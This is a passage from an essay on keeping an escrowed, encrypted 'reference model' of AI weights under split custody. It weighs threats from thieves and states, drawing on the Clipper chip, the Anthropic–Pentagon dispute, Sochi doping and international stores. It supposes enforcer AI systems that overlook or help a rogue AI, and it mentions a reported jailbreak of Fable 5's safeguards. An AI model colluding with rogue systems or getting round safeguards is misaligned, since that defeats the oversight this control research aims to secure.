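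The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any Character.AI sale. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's 48-page draft contract left out all nine. Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the opening bidder one day after that company was formed. Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* reported that 42 attorneys general were objecting by then. They complained that the agreement did not limit what the buyer could do with the data afterwards, including selling it.

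The objectors had some influence. The US Trustee, an official who oversees bankruptcy cases, argued that the company's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data but did not mention selling it. The court then ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the app and business for $24.7 million in cash, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Other users' data will pass to it with the platform, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*.

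The attorneys general asked the judge to exclude from the sales any models trained on sensitive data. Jones says they cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built from improperly obtained information. The judge still had to approve the sales at a hearing set for 7 December. Geoghegan (2026) reported in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that the attorneys general and the privacy watchdog asked on 3 December to delay the hearing by a week.

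These objectors could rely on privacy law and on the company's own published promises. People who depended on a reference model might have neither, and no official has the job of defending a standard of comparison. Even a successful objection could harm them if the remedy was to destroy the model. They would be safer if an independent holder had taken ownership of a copy years before the company ran into trouble.

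### Draft terms for the example model

For the 2-terabyte model with seven custodians, the developer, the regulator, the custodians and the holder could agree on these terms:

1. The holder keeps one encrypted copy and a standby holder in another city keeps a second. Neither has a key share. A trust owns the drives, and the regulator has a permanent licence to run the model for comparison.
2. The regulator or any custodian may request an opening if the enforcers fall below an agreed score on the recorded questions two months in a row, or if they overlook or help a rogue system in a serious incident. The custodians also open the model every five years to confirm that they still can.
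3. A panel of three decides by majority, within 14 days, whether one of these events has occurred. The regulator and the developer each choose one member, and those two choose the third. If anyone fails to choose in time, an arbitration body named in the contract does it instead.
4. If the panel agrees, the holder brings the encrypted drive to the ceremony. Four custodians must still consent, and nobody takes the weights away.
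5. An objection from the developer does not delay the opening unless a court orders a delay.
6. If the holder fails a monthly check, becomes insolvent or changes owner, the standby holder takes over within ten days and the trust appoints a new standby.
7. The developer pays thirty years of costs into the trust before it deploys the enforcers.

The second term deliberately omits the developer's bankruptcy, because a bankrupt developer's enforcers may still be working well and every opening exposes the weights to some risk. In software escrow, bankruptcy is a standard reason for release because the customer has lost its only source of repairs.

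Because the panel and the custodians are separate, neither can open the model alone. A corrupt panel could declare a false emergency, but four custodians would still have to cooperate. The custodians could also wrongly refuse, and these terms provide no way to open the model if they do. An opening would take about six weeks from the request, including the 30 days' public notice.

VITA's escrow clause makes the supplier pay all the costs, but according to its more realistic guidance, agencies will normally have to pay, typically $1,000 to $2,000 a year. Escrow for AI systems costs more. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* advertises a service from $599 a month, so two holders at that price would cost about $430,000 over thirty years. Six scheduled openings of 40 person-days each, at $1,000 a day, would add $240,000. Audits, equipment and inflation would raise the total, perhaps several times over, since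 an ordinary commercial vault is not built to resist foreign intelligence services. If the fees were paid in advance, the developer couldn't pressure a holder by withholding them, though whoever pays a holder may influence it in other ways.

### The Clipper chip

Many cryptographers distrust escrow because of what happened when the US government tried to apply it to encryption keys. In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government worried criminals would use the device and persuaded the company to switch to a new chip. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the cipher for the chip, called Clipper, which the government announced in April 1993.

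Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government divided between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field along with the encrypted conversation. The field contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the call's 80-bit key (encrypted with the permanent key), and a 16-bit checksum. Police with a warrant could intercept the field, look up the serial number, obtain both halves of the permanent key, and use them to decrypt the call's key.

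The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the field looked valid. But it didn't have the other chip's permanent key, so it couldn't check whether the field really contained the key for the call. It could test only the 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could try random fields until one passed. The conversation would be as secret as before, but the police couldn't use the field to decrypt it.

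The government replied, in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, that the flaw did not weaken users' privacy. It quoted Blaze's remark that a 28-minute search was too slow for setting up a phone call, and added that anyone avoiding wiretaps would probably choose a simpler method, such as a device without escrow. This was a reasonable defence of the chip's engineering, but it also implied that the criminals the policy was meant to catch could avoid using the chip.

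Clipper was defunct by 1996. Blaze thinks it would have failed even with a better checksum, because the growing database of keys was an attractive target and because the special hardware was expensive when software could encrypt calls for almost nothing. The need for Clipper also proved smaller than officials had feared. In 2010, US investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence.

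*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) set out the general case against similar access when British and American leaders asked for it again. Stored keys that open everything attract attackers, and a dishonest or careless keyholder can compromise them all at once. Extra access routes also make systems more complicated, which creates new flaws. In Greece, unknown people used the lawful wiretapping feature of a telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. The NSA found security problems in every switch it tested that had such a feature.

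### One file instead of millions of calls

Much of this objection depends on speed and scale. Abelson and colleagues note that security engineers would normally keep very valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but that police could not do so because they wanted rapid access. Custodians who open one file every few years can do both. They also have one system to secure, instead of countless apps used by thousands of police agencies. They can open the model in front of witnesses, whereas wiretaps have to be secret, which makes them harder to test.

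Escrow also changes less for a model than for a call or message. Modern messaging systems delete each key soon after use, so a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Key escrow removes that protection by preserving a way to read them. A reference model, however, is useful only if it is kept, and its developer will often keep a copy anyway. When the developer does, escrow adds the risk of one more encrypted copy. If the developer would otherwise have deleted the model, escrow creates all of the risk.

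The argument about targets applies fully here. A telephone company can replace a stolen key and protect future calls, but replacing the key to the weights doesn't help once a thief has decrypted them. Because there is only one file, every attacker also knows what to look for. The small scale also doesn't settle who should control the key when several governments distrust one another, a question that Abelson and colleagues considered one of the main obstacles to escrow.

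The flaw Blaze found also has a close parallel here, because the holder of a sealed model, like the receiving chip, can check only the outside of what it receives. The tests before sealing and the openings every five years are meant to check the rest, and a holder looking to save money would be tempted to drop them first.

The advantages over Clipper last only while access stays slow and rare. If a government insisted on answers from the original within an hour, the custodians would have to keep their shares online and a machine always ready, which is the kind of system Abelson and colleagues warned against.

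## Seizure and compulsion by states

Unlike thieves and spies, a government that wants the original can order the custodians to hand over what they hold, send police to the storage site, and imprison anyone who refuses. How well the safeguards work depends on why the government wants the model.

| What the state wants | Effect of a public fingerprint | Effect of a 4-of-7 key |
|---|---|---|
| To use the model | None, because the genuine model has the right fingerprint | Prevents it until the state controls four shares, or the machine that is running the model |
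| To alter the model | Reveals the change to anyone who checks | Stops the state from reading and editing the weights, but not from swapping the whole file |
| To deny it to others | None | The state has to remove four shares, or take every encrypted copy |
| To have another model recognised in its place | Proves that the two models differ | None |

If the custodians use a public key to encrypt the file key, a state could encrypt a different model with the same public key and leave it in the vault. The custodians would be able to open the substitute, so they need to check the encrypted file against the published fingerprint first. A government could also replace the standard openly, without touching the vault, by naming a new model in a regulation.

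None of this protects a copy the developer has kept. A state that wants to use the model can go to the developer, and the seven custodians may never hear about it.

### From police raids to informal pressure

Physical seizure is quick, but it yields only what is in the building: an encrypted drive and perhaps one key share. A raid during an opening is much worse, because the readable weights are then in a computer's memory.

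A court order is slower and gives the custodian a chance to object. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, ruling that Congress had chosen not to grant that power.

A secret order prevents public debate about whether the custodian should comply. In 2013, the FBI obtained secret orders for the private key of Lavabit, a small American email company. The investigators wanted one user's data, but the key protected every user's connection. The owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied the key as an 11-page printout in tiny type. A court then fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. He complied and closed the company, but could not tell customers why. Compelling one person was enough because he held the whole key. If seven custodians in one country shared a key, each could receive a secret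 order without knowing that the others had too.

Governments can also use production laws, which require companies to supply goods or services, and export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. Or officials can warn a company about what might happen if it does not cooperate. The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 involved all three.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

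US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

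On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act. According to a senior defence official cited in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, the Act would force Anthropic to adapt its model to the military's needs, without any safeguards. Claude was then the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work.

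The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president broad power over private industry for national defence. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), what the Act can compel depends on the demand. It clearly lets the government have its orders filled first for a product that a company already sells. Whether the government can also make the company drop its limits on use is disputed. Officials could say they want the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it offers nobody Claude without those limits, so the government is demanding a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the law's sweeping language about allocating services arguably favours the government.

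An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and the regulations by default let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether training choices are protected speech. But disobeying an order under the Act can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. If the threat of an order were credible enough, the government might not need to issue one.

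Custodians of a sealed model sell nothing, so they have no other customers over whom the government could claim priority. But an order to hand over a drive they already hold might be easier to defend than forced retraining, because it would not require them to make anything new. No court appears to have considered either point.

### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic did not agree, and the government chose the designation instead of the Act. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designations followed within days, under two statutes.

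Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company could disable or alter its model during a military operation, that the model could drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations and had become hostile in the press.

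A fingerprint could settle whether a delivered model had changed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down delivered models. They stay the same until a new model replaces them, and the department tests each new model first. On 27 August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the first statute.

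The second statute is broader, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under it by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating the product, whatever the company's motive. The restrictions had stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, and the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved those refusals. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter a deployed model, but the majority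 found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage, not a company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

A fingerprint can't resolve the majority's concern about what training had put into the model before delivery. A government that distrusts the developer might make the same objection to a sealed original.

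On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the rehearing.

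### An order that took effect the same day

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public. Two days later, Amazon called officials to report that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

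Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A law firm's account on Mondaq instead describes the 90 minutes as the deadline in the Commerce Department's directive. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, from accessing either model. The company had no effective way to check users' nationality, as Fortune (2026) reported, so it disabled the models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

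The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. Officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the government had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

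A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix a problem and that it was given no details on the first call. In its statement, Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

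The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos for some vetted users on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, but kept the right to reimpose them. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch".

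Officials can also get companies to comply without an order. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request that same month. The administration describes its review of new models as voluntary, but the Cato Institute reports that Michael has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The institute considers this a form of coercion. Custodians may give in to such pressure without leaving a legal document for a court to examine.

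### Faster than any quorum

The government could stop people from using Fable and Mythos without having the weights, because it had legal power over the company whose staff could switch them off. The models were unavailable less than five hours after the written directive arrived. The example custodians, by contrast, would need about six weeks to open their model under the draft escrow terms.

An order like the one of 12 June could also prevent a quorum, even if the state seized nothing. If four of the seven custodians were foreigners and the only suitable machine was in the United States, those four could not lawfully help open the model there. Sending the file abroad might violate the same order. The custodians' citizenship therefore matters as well as where they live.

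Courts may reverse such measures, but they take longer. A judge first blocked the February measures on 26 March, 27 days after the announcement, and the final ruling in that case took six months. In the other case, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. It gave less weight to a company's financial losses than to judicial interference in military supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. A late victory can restore customers' access, but it would help custodians much less if a state had already forced them to open the original, because no judge can ensure that every copy of the weights is gone.

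### The sample swaps at Sochi

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russia's security service secretly opened sealed bottles of athletes' urine in a building it helped to guard. Each athlete's sample went into two bottles. The laboratory tested the first and kept the second sealed in case of a dispute. The caps locked with a toothed metal ring, and anti-doping officials believed nobody could remove a cap without breaking it.

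Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's director, revealed the scheme in *The New York Times* in May 2016, after leaving Russia. At night, the staff passed sealed bottles of urine from chosen athletes through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. An officer of the FSB, the security service, took the bottles away and returned them open, with the caps undamaged. The staff replaced the urine with clean samples that the athletes had provided months earlier. They added salt or water to match the density recorded on the original form, then put the caps back on.

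The Olympic authorities had kept the bottles, so investigators could test this story. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, led an inquiry for the World Anti-Doping Agency. The inquiry's experts showed that someone with the right tools could remove and reuse the caps, and they found scratches inside caps from suspect samples. Some of the urine contained more salt than a human body could produce. Two samples from female ice hockey players contained male DNA. The Russian government denied running a doping programme.

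It was harder to prove what had happened to each athlete's sample. In February 2018, the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the penalties of 28 of the 39 Russian athletes whose appeals it decided, because it found insufficient evidence against each of them. It upheld the findings of doping violations against the other 11.

A published fingerprint would make a swap like the one at Sochi much harder with a model. Anyone can check a file against the fingerprint, whereas nobody at Sochi had recorded a value that only the original urine could match. But a key share in a sealed bag is easier to attack than a urine sample, because the state doesn't have to replace anything. It can open the bag, photograph the 32 bytes and close the bag again, and the share will pass every later check.

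Sealed bags are therefore weak protection in a building that a hostile state controls. A custodian could keep the share in a device that also requires a passphrase, and the group could refresh all the shares after any unexplained access. An opening can also stay secret for years. The public learned about Sochi more than two years later, and only because a participant talked.

### What the countermeasures can do

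Spreading the shares across several countries is the strongest defence against an order from one government, provided that no state can coerce four of the seven custodians. A state can coerce custodians who live elsewhere by arresting them when they visit, threatening their relatives, or giving orders to their employers. The encrypted copies must also be in several countries, or a state could deny everyone the model by seizing the drives, even without any shares.

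If newspapers, courts and universities in several countries hold copies of the original model's fingerprint, a government cannot quietly change it. The enforcers' contracts could also name that fingerprint. This would make it harder for the government to replace the model openly, because it would have to change those contracts or the law in public.

A 30-day wait before unsealing gives custodians time to go to court. In Anthropic's case the first injunction took 27 days, though one case is weak evidence for choosing the length of the wait. People outside the state's reach must also enforce the wait. If it is only a setting on a machine, the government can order a technician to change it. Custodians abroad can refuse to use their shares until the wait ends.

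**Notice of demands.** Custodians can promise to publish every demand they receive, unless the law forbids it. To get around secret orders, each could sign a monthly statement that they have received none. If a statement is missing, the others refuse to open the model until they know why. It is uncertain whether courts would let a custodian stop signing or would treat the silence as a forbidden disclosure. Forgotten statements would also cause false alarms. Seven custodians would have 84 statements to sign a year, so if each forgets one time in a hundred, the group can expect almost one false alarm a year.

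**Duress procedures.** A custodian could have a second passphrase that appears to work but produces a false share and alerts the others. This might deceive a robber for a few minutes, but a state would soon notice that the file had not opened. Interrogators could also demand both passphrases, since a well-documented system would describe the second one. The alarm is more useful than the deception, because the remaining custodians can refuse to take part and refresh their shares without the captured custodian. Custodians are also safer if everyone knows that none of them can open the model alone, even under coercion.

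**Destruction on seizure.** Some hardware security modules erase their keys when they detect tampering, and a device holding a key share could do the same. Erasing a 32-byte key takes an instant, but overwriting a 2-terabyte drive can take hours.

Destruction protects confidentiality by giving up availability. Suppose that a state can raid all seven custodians. It gets every share that is not erased, and four shares are enough to open the model, so at least four devices must erase themselves to stop it. That leaves at most three shares, too few for the custodians ever to open the model again. A state that only wants to deny others the model could even set off the erasures deliberately.

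The rule works better when the state can reach no more than three custodians. All three devices can then erase themselves, and the remaining four custodians can still create new shares. They would have to do so quickly, because losing one more share would lock the model permanently. Destroying something after a court has demanded it is a crime in many countries, and automating the erasure might not protect the custodian who set it up.

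### The case for state access in an emergency

These defences would also obstruct a government with a good reason to act. Suppose that enforcers in hospitals and power grids start to ignore a rogue AI system that is spreading. Officials can pause the enforcers without access to the original, but that would leave the rogue system unopposed. They might need to know whether the approved model would have recognised the rogue system, and six weeks would be far too long to wait.

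A government can also claim more democratic authority than seven private custodians. In February, Hegseth said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide the fate of the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but argues that courts must give weight to what the military needs from a supplier it depends on. Anthropic, while objecting to the June order, said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

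Custodians may find it difficult to recognise a real emergency in time. In the designation cases, the California court found that the government had shown no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, while the Washington court accepted that the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. Both courts had months to study the dispute, but custodians might have an hour to make a similar judgement.

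The custodians could limit the harm from a wrong decision by giving the government the model's answers and keeping the weights. Four custodians in different countries could be on call to open the model within two days, ask it only a fixed list of questions, and publish the request afterwards. Two days would leave courts little time to intervene, and the custodians would have to keep their shares close at hand, where a state could seize them more easily.

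## Custody shared among several countries

Spreading the key shares across several countries prevents any single government from opening the model alone. For example, each of the seven custodians of the 2-terabyte model could come from a different country. The custodians would then have to agree on where to keep the encrypted file, in which country to open it, and what to do when their governments have a dispute.

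### Where the file and the key can go

The cheapest arrangement keeps one encrypted file in one country and sends only the key shares abroad. Each foreign custodian needs little more than a safe and a small device. An opening can be quick because joint decryption lets the foreign custodians take part from home. However, their only evidence of what is happening in the room is then a signed statement from the machine and the host's word. The weak point is the single file, which the host country could withhold from the others or a fire could destroy.

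The custodians could instead put a full encrypted copy in every country. At the commercial escrow price of $599 a month quoted earlier, seven copies would cost about $50,000 a year before any extra security. No host could deny the model to the rest, and the custodians could unseal it in any country still willing. But thieves could steal the encrypted file from any of seven places.

An international body with its own premises, staff and legal immunities is the most expensive option and by far the slowest to create. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, needed nine years to establish a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. Its board approved the plan in December 2010, the IAEA and Kazakhstan signed a host agreement in August 2015, and the last delivery of uranium arrived in December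 2019. Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that donors pledged $150 million to cover set-up and running costs until 2036. Some of that money bought 90 tonnes of uranium, so a vault for a few drives should cost far less, but the negotiations might take just as long. Once the body existed, its permanent staff could prepare an unsealing within days.

Whichever arrangement the countries choose, each opening will take place in one country, whose police could raid the room while the weights are readable. Immune premises help most during an opening, because a raid would break a treaty. This gives the host a reason not to raid, but it doesn't stop a host that is willing to accept the consequences. The countries could combine all three arrangements by keeping copies in several places, spreading the shares over all seven countries, and using an immune site only for openings. They could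 then seal the model without waiting nine years for the site.

### Smallpox, reactor fuel and seeds

Three international stores have already had to answer the questions that a reference model would raise.

| | Smallpox virus | Reactor fuel | Crop seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Atlanta, United States, and Koltsovo, Russia | Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan | Svalbard, Norway |
| Who owns it? | Unclear | The IAEA | Each depositor owns its own seeds |
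| Who guards it? | A government laboratory in each country | The Kazakh plant where it is stored | Norway, with two partner organisations |
| Who may open it? | The two laboratories, for research that an international committee approves | The IAEA's Director General, under criteria set by its board | Only the depositor |
| What went wrong? | An unapproved move, a long gap between inspections, and decades of dispute over destroying it | Slow set-up, and a delivery route that depends on Russia or China | Meltwater in the entrance tunnel |

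In the 1970s, a vaccination campaign by the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated smallpox, which had killed about three in ten of the people it infected. In a 1975 survey, 74 laboratories reported having samples of the virus. *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (Tucker, 2009) describes how WHO persuaded countries to destroy their samples or hand them over, so that by 1983 only laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow were authorized to keep any. WHO had no power to check, so it relied on what each country reported. *Smallpox Vials Found in FDA Storage*, in The Scientist, reports that in 2014 vials labelled as smallpox and dating from the 1950s turned up in a US government storage room near Washington. Forgotten copies of a model are at least as likely, so the custodians should have the developer's servers searched before they rely on the seal.

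A defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme told the CIA in 1992 that a Siberian laboratory called Vector had helped turn smallpox into a weapon. Two years later, Russia moved its official smallpox collection from Moscow to Vector without asking WHO first. Russia had a reason to move the virus, because security at the Moscow institute was poor, but WHO could not prevent the move or choose the destination.

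Nobody had settled who owned the samples. In 2007, WHO asked the countries that had handed over their collections about ownership. Of the seven that replied, one maintained that it still owned its samples, and the others had waived their rights or never put anything about ownership in writing. Hammond (2011), in *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia*, a brief for a campaign group, argues that the virus is an international resource and that WHO's members can withdraw the two countries' authority to store it at any time. The members may have that right, but they have no means of collecting the vials. A part-owner could also ask to send its own scientists, and Tucker points out that each additional group with access increases the risk of an accident or theft. The countries that share a reference model should agree in writing, before anyone deposits a drive, that none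 of them owns the model individually.

WHO has a say over how the laboratories use the virus. Its expert committee oversees all work with live virus (WHO, *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*). Moss and Smith (2021), in *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication*, introduce one study the committee approved, which developed a way to study the infection in mice. WHO's rules also call for an inspection of each laboratory every two years, but its *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap the pandemic may partly explain. Even regular inspections leave the host in charge. In a report on the Atlanta laboratory, WHO (2017) said the laboratory remained responsible for storing the virus safely.

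Inspectors could compare the fingerprints of two encrypted copies of a reference model, which would quickly reveal a difference between them. Inspectors of the two smallpox collections cannot use one to check the other because the collections contain different strains.

The IAEA's fuel reserve has much clearer rules. The host agreement in *On the ratification of the Agreement* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2016) makes the IAEA the legal owner of the uranium and protects it from search, confiscation and expropriation by any branch of the Kazakh government. The IAEA may fit its own locks and seals. Nobody may enter without the Director General's consent, except for safety and security inspections, the operator's agreed work, and emergencies that require urgent action. The operator must record every such entry and report it to the IAEA as soon as possible.

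A record protects uranium well because nobody can remove 60 large steel cylinders unnoticed. But someone who entered a model vault during a fire alarm could copy a drive in a few hours and leave everything in place. Encryption makes this much less serious, as long as the host does not also control four shares. Encryption does not help during an opening, so the agreement should let the operators cut the machine's power before any emergency team enters. The readable weights would then fade from its memory within minutes at most.

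The IAEA also has an efficient way to decide who gets fuel. According to the IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the Bank*, a country must have lost its supply through exceptional circumstances, be unable to get fuel elsewhere, and have a clean inspection record. It must also pay to restock the reserve. The board agreed on these criteria in advance and the Director General applies them to each request, so rival governments do not have to vote on each one. However, approval does not guarantee delivery, and the first shipment into Kazakhstan took more than four weeks by truck, ship and train, partly through Russia. An opened model's answers can cross a border much more easily, but foreign custodians and inspectors may still need visas.

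The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 on a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, stores duplicate seeds for gene banks around the world. Norway owns the building but not the seeds. Each gene bank sends sealed boxes that only it may take back. ICARDA, an international agricultural research centre, made the first withdrawal in 2015, taking about 38,000 samples after the Syrian war had cut it off from its gene bank near Aleppo. It regrew them in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh seeds back to Svalbard. In 2016, meltwater ran into the vault's entrance tunnel but froze before it reached the seeds. Norway later rebuilt the tunnel.

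These terms would work well for encrypted copies of a model. Each country could leave a sealed copy with a neutral host and take it back without asking anyone. The terms are less useful for deciding when to open the model, because the seven countries would share one original and no single depositor could decide for all of them.

### When the host or supplier is not neutral

Before 2022, Russia's central bank kept a large part of its foreign reserves in the European Union, mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU froze about €210 billion of the bank's assets. About €185 billion of this is at Euroclear, according to Mediafax's *Încă nu există o soluție miraculoasă*. Russia still owns the assets but cannot use them. At first, the freeze expired every six months unless every member state agreed to renew it, so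 a single government could have ended it. The EU made the freeze indefinite in December 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026).

Both sides' decisions have affected Euroclear. In May 2026 a Moscow court ruled for Russia's central bank and ordered the company to pay more than $250 billion in damages. Euroclear then sued the bank in Belgium to block the judgment, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). Sanctions and Russian countermeasures led to €233 million in direct costs for the company in the first nine months of 2026. It has also passed €8 billion of the income from the assets to the EU to support Ukraine.

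Berliner Zeitung's *Euroclear warnt vor Zugriff auf russische Milliarden* describes a campaign to move the Russian assets held at Euroclear to a new EU body, which would also take over the debt to Russia. Edwin De Pauw, a Euroclear manager, doubted in November that this would free the company from liability, because Russia could still try to enforce judgments against it in other countries. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said that moving the assets without the matching liabilities would bankrupt the company. The European Commission has instead proposed borrowing up to €45 billion on the markets for Ukraine, and future income from the assets might help repay the loan. The assets remain at Euroclear, and the EU has not confiscated them in nearly five years of war.

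The EU had a strong reason for the freeze, and a government that froze a reference model during a war would probably believe it had one too. But unlike money, the complete encrypted model can be in all seven countries at once, so a host that freezes one copy deprives nobody of the model. The host can still withhold its key share and refuse to let anyone use an opening machine on its territory. The countries should also agree in advance to cover a private holder's legal costs, because a company facing bankruptcy will find it hard to resist whichever government threatens it most.

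A company based in a neutral country can also have a partisan owner that it keeps secret. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, and Switzerland's neutrality helped it win their trust. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and rigged its machines so that they could read many of the customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in February 2020. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about it since 1993. Many of the company's employees did not know about it. One salesman, who had no idea who owned the company, spent nine months in prison in Iran in 1992 and 1993 on suspicion of spying.

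If such a company supplied the devices that held four of the seven key shares, its owners could open the model without asking any of the countries, and all seven custodians could honestly deny having leaked anything. Each country should therefore build its own device or buy it from a supplier that the others do not use. Shamir's method is short enough that each country can program it independently and compare results with the others. Random numbers are harder to check, because a rigged generator can produce numbers that look random to everyone except its designer. If the countries generate the key jointly, using the commitments described earlier, the key is unpredictable as long as at least one of them uses a generator that is not rigged.

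### Counting who can open and who can block

The seven countries will probably not act independently. Suppose that three are allies in bloc A, two in bloc B and two in bloc C. A plain 4-of-7 rule allows any of 35 groups of four to open the model, and 11 of those groups leave out a whole bloc. Four of the 11 consist of all of A and one outsider, six consist of two members of A with both members of B or both members of C, and one consists of all of B and C. A rule that also requires at least one member of every bloc excludes these 11 groups and leaves 24.

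The extra condition matters most if the three members of A conspire. Under the plain rule, they need one more share. If each of the other four countries has an independent 5% chance of selling its share to them or losing it to their spies, their chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Under the bloc rule, they need a share from B and another from C, and their chance of getting both is (1 − 0.95²)², or about 0.95%.

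In return, each small bloc gets a veto. If both members of B, or both members of C, refuse to take part, no one can open the model. An accidental lockout also becomes more likely, because losing both shares in a small bloc locks everyone out. With the 5% chance of loss per share used earlier, the risk rises from 0.019% to 0.52%.

A plain 5-of-7 rule would be a simpler way to restrain A:

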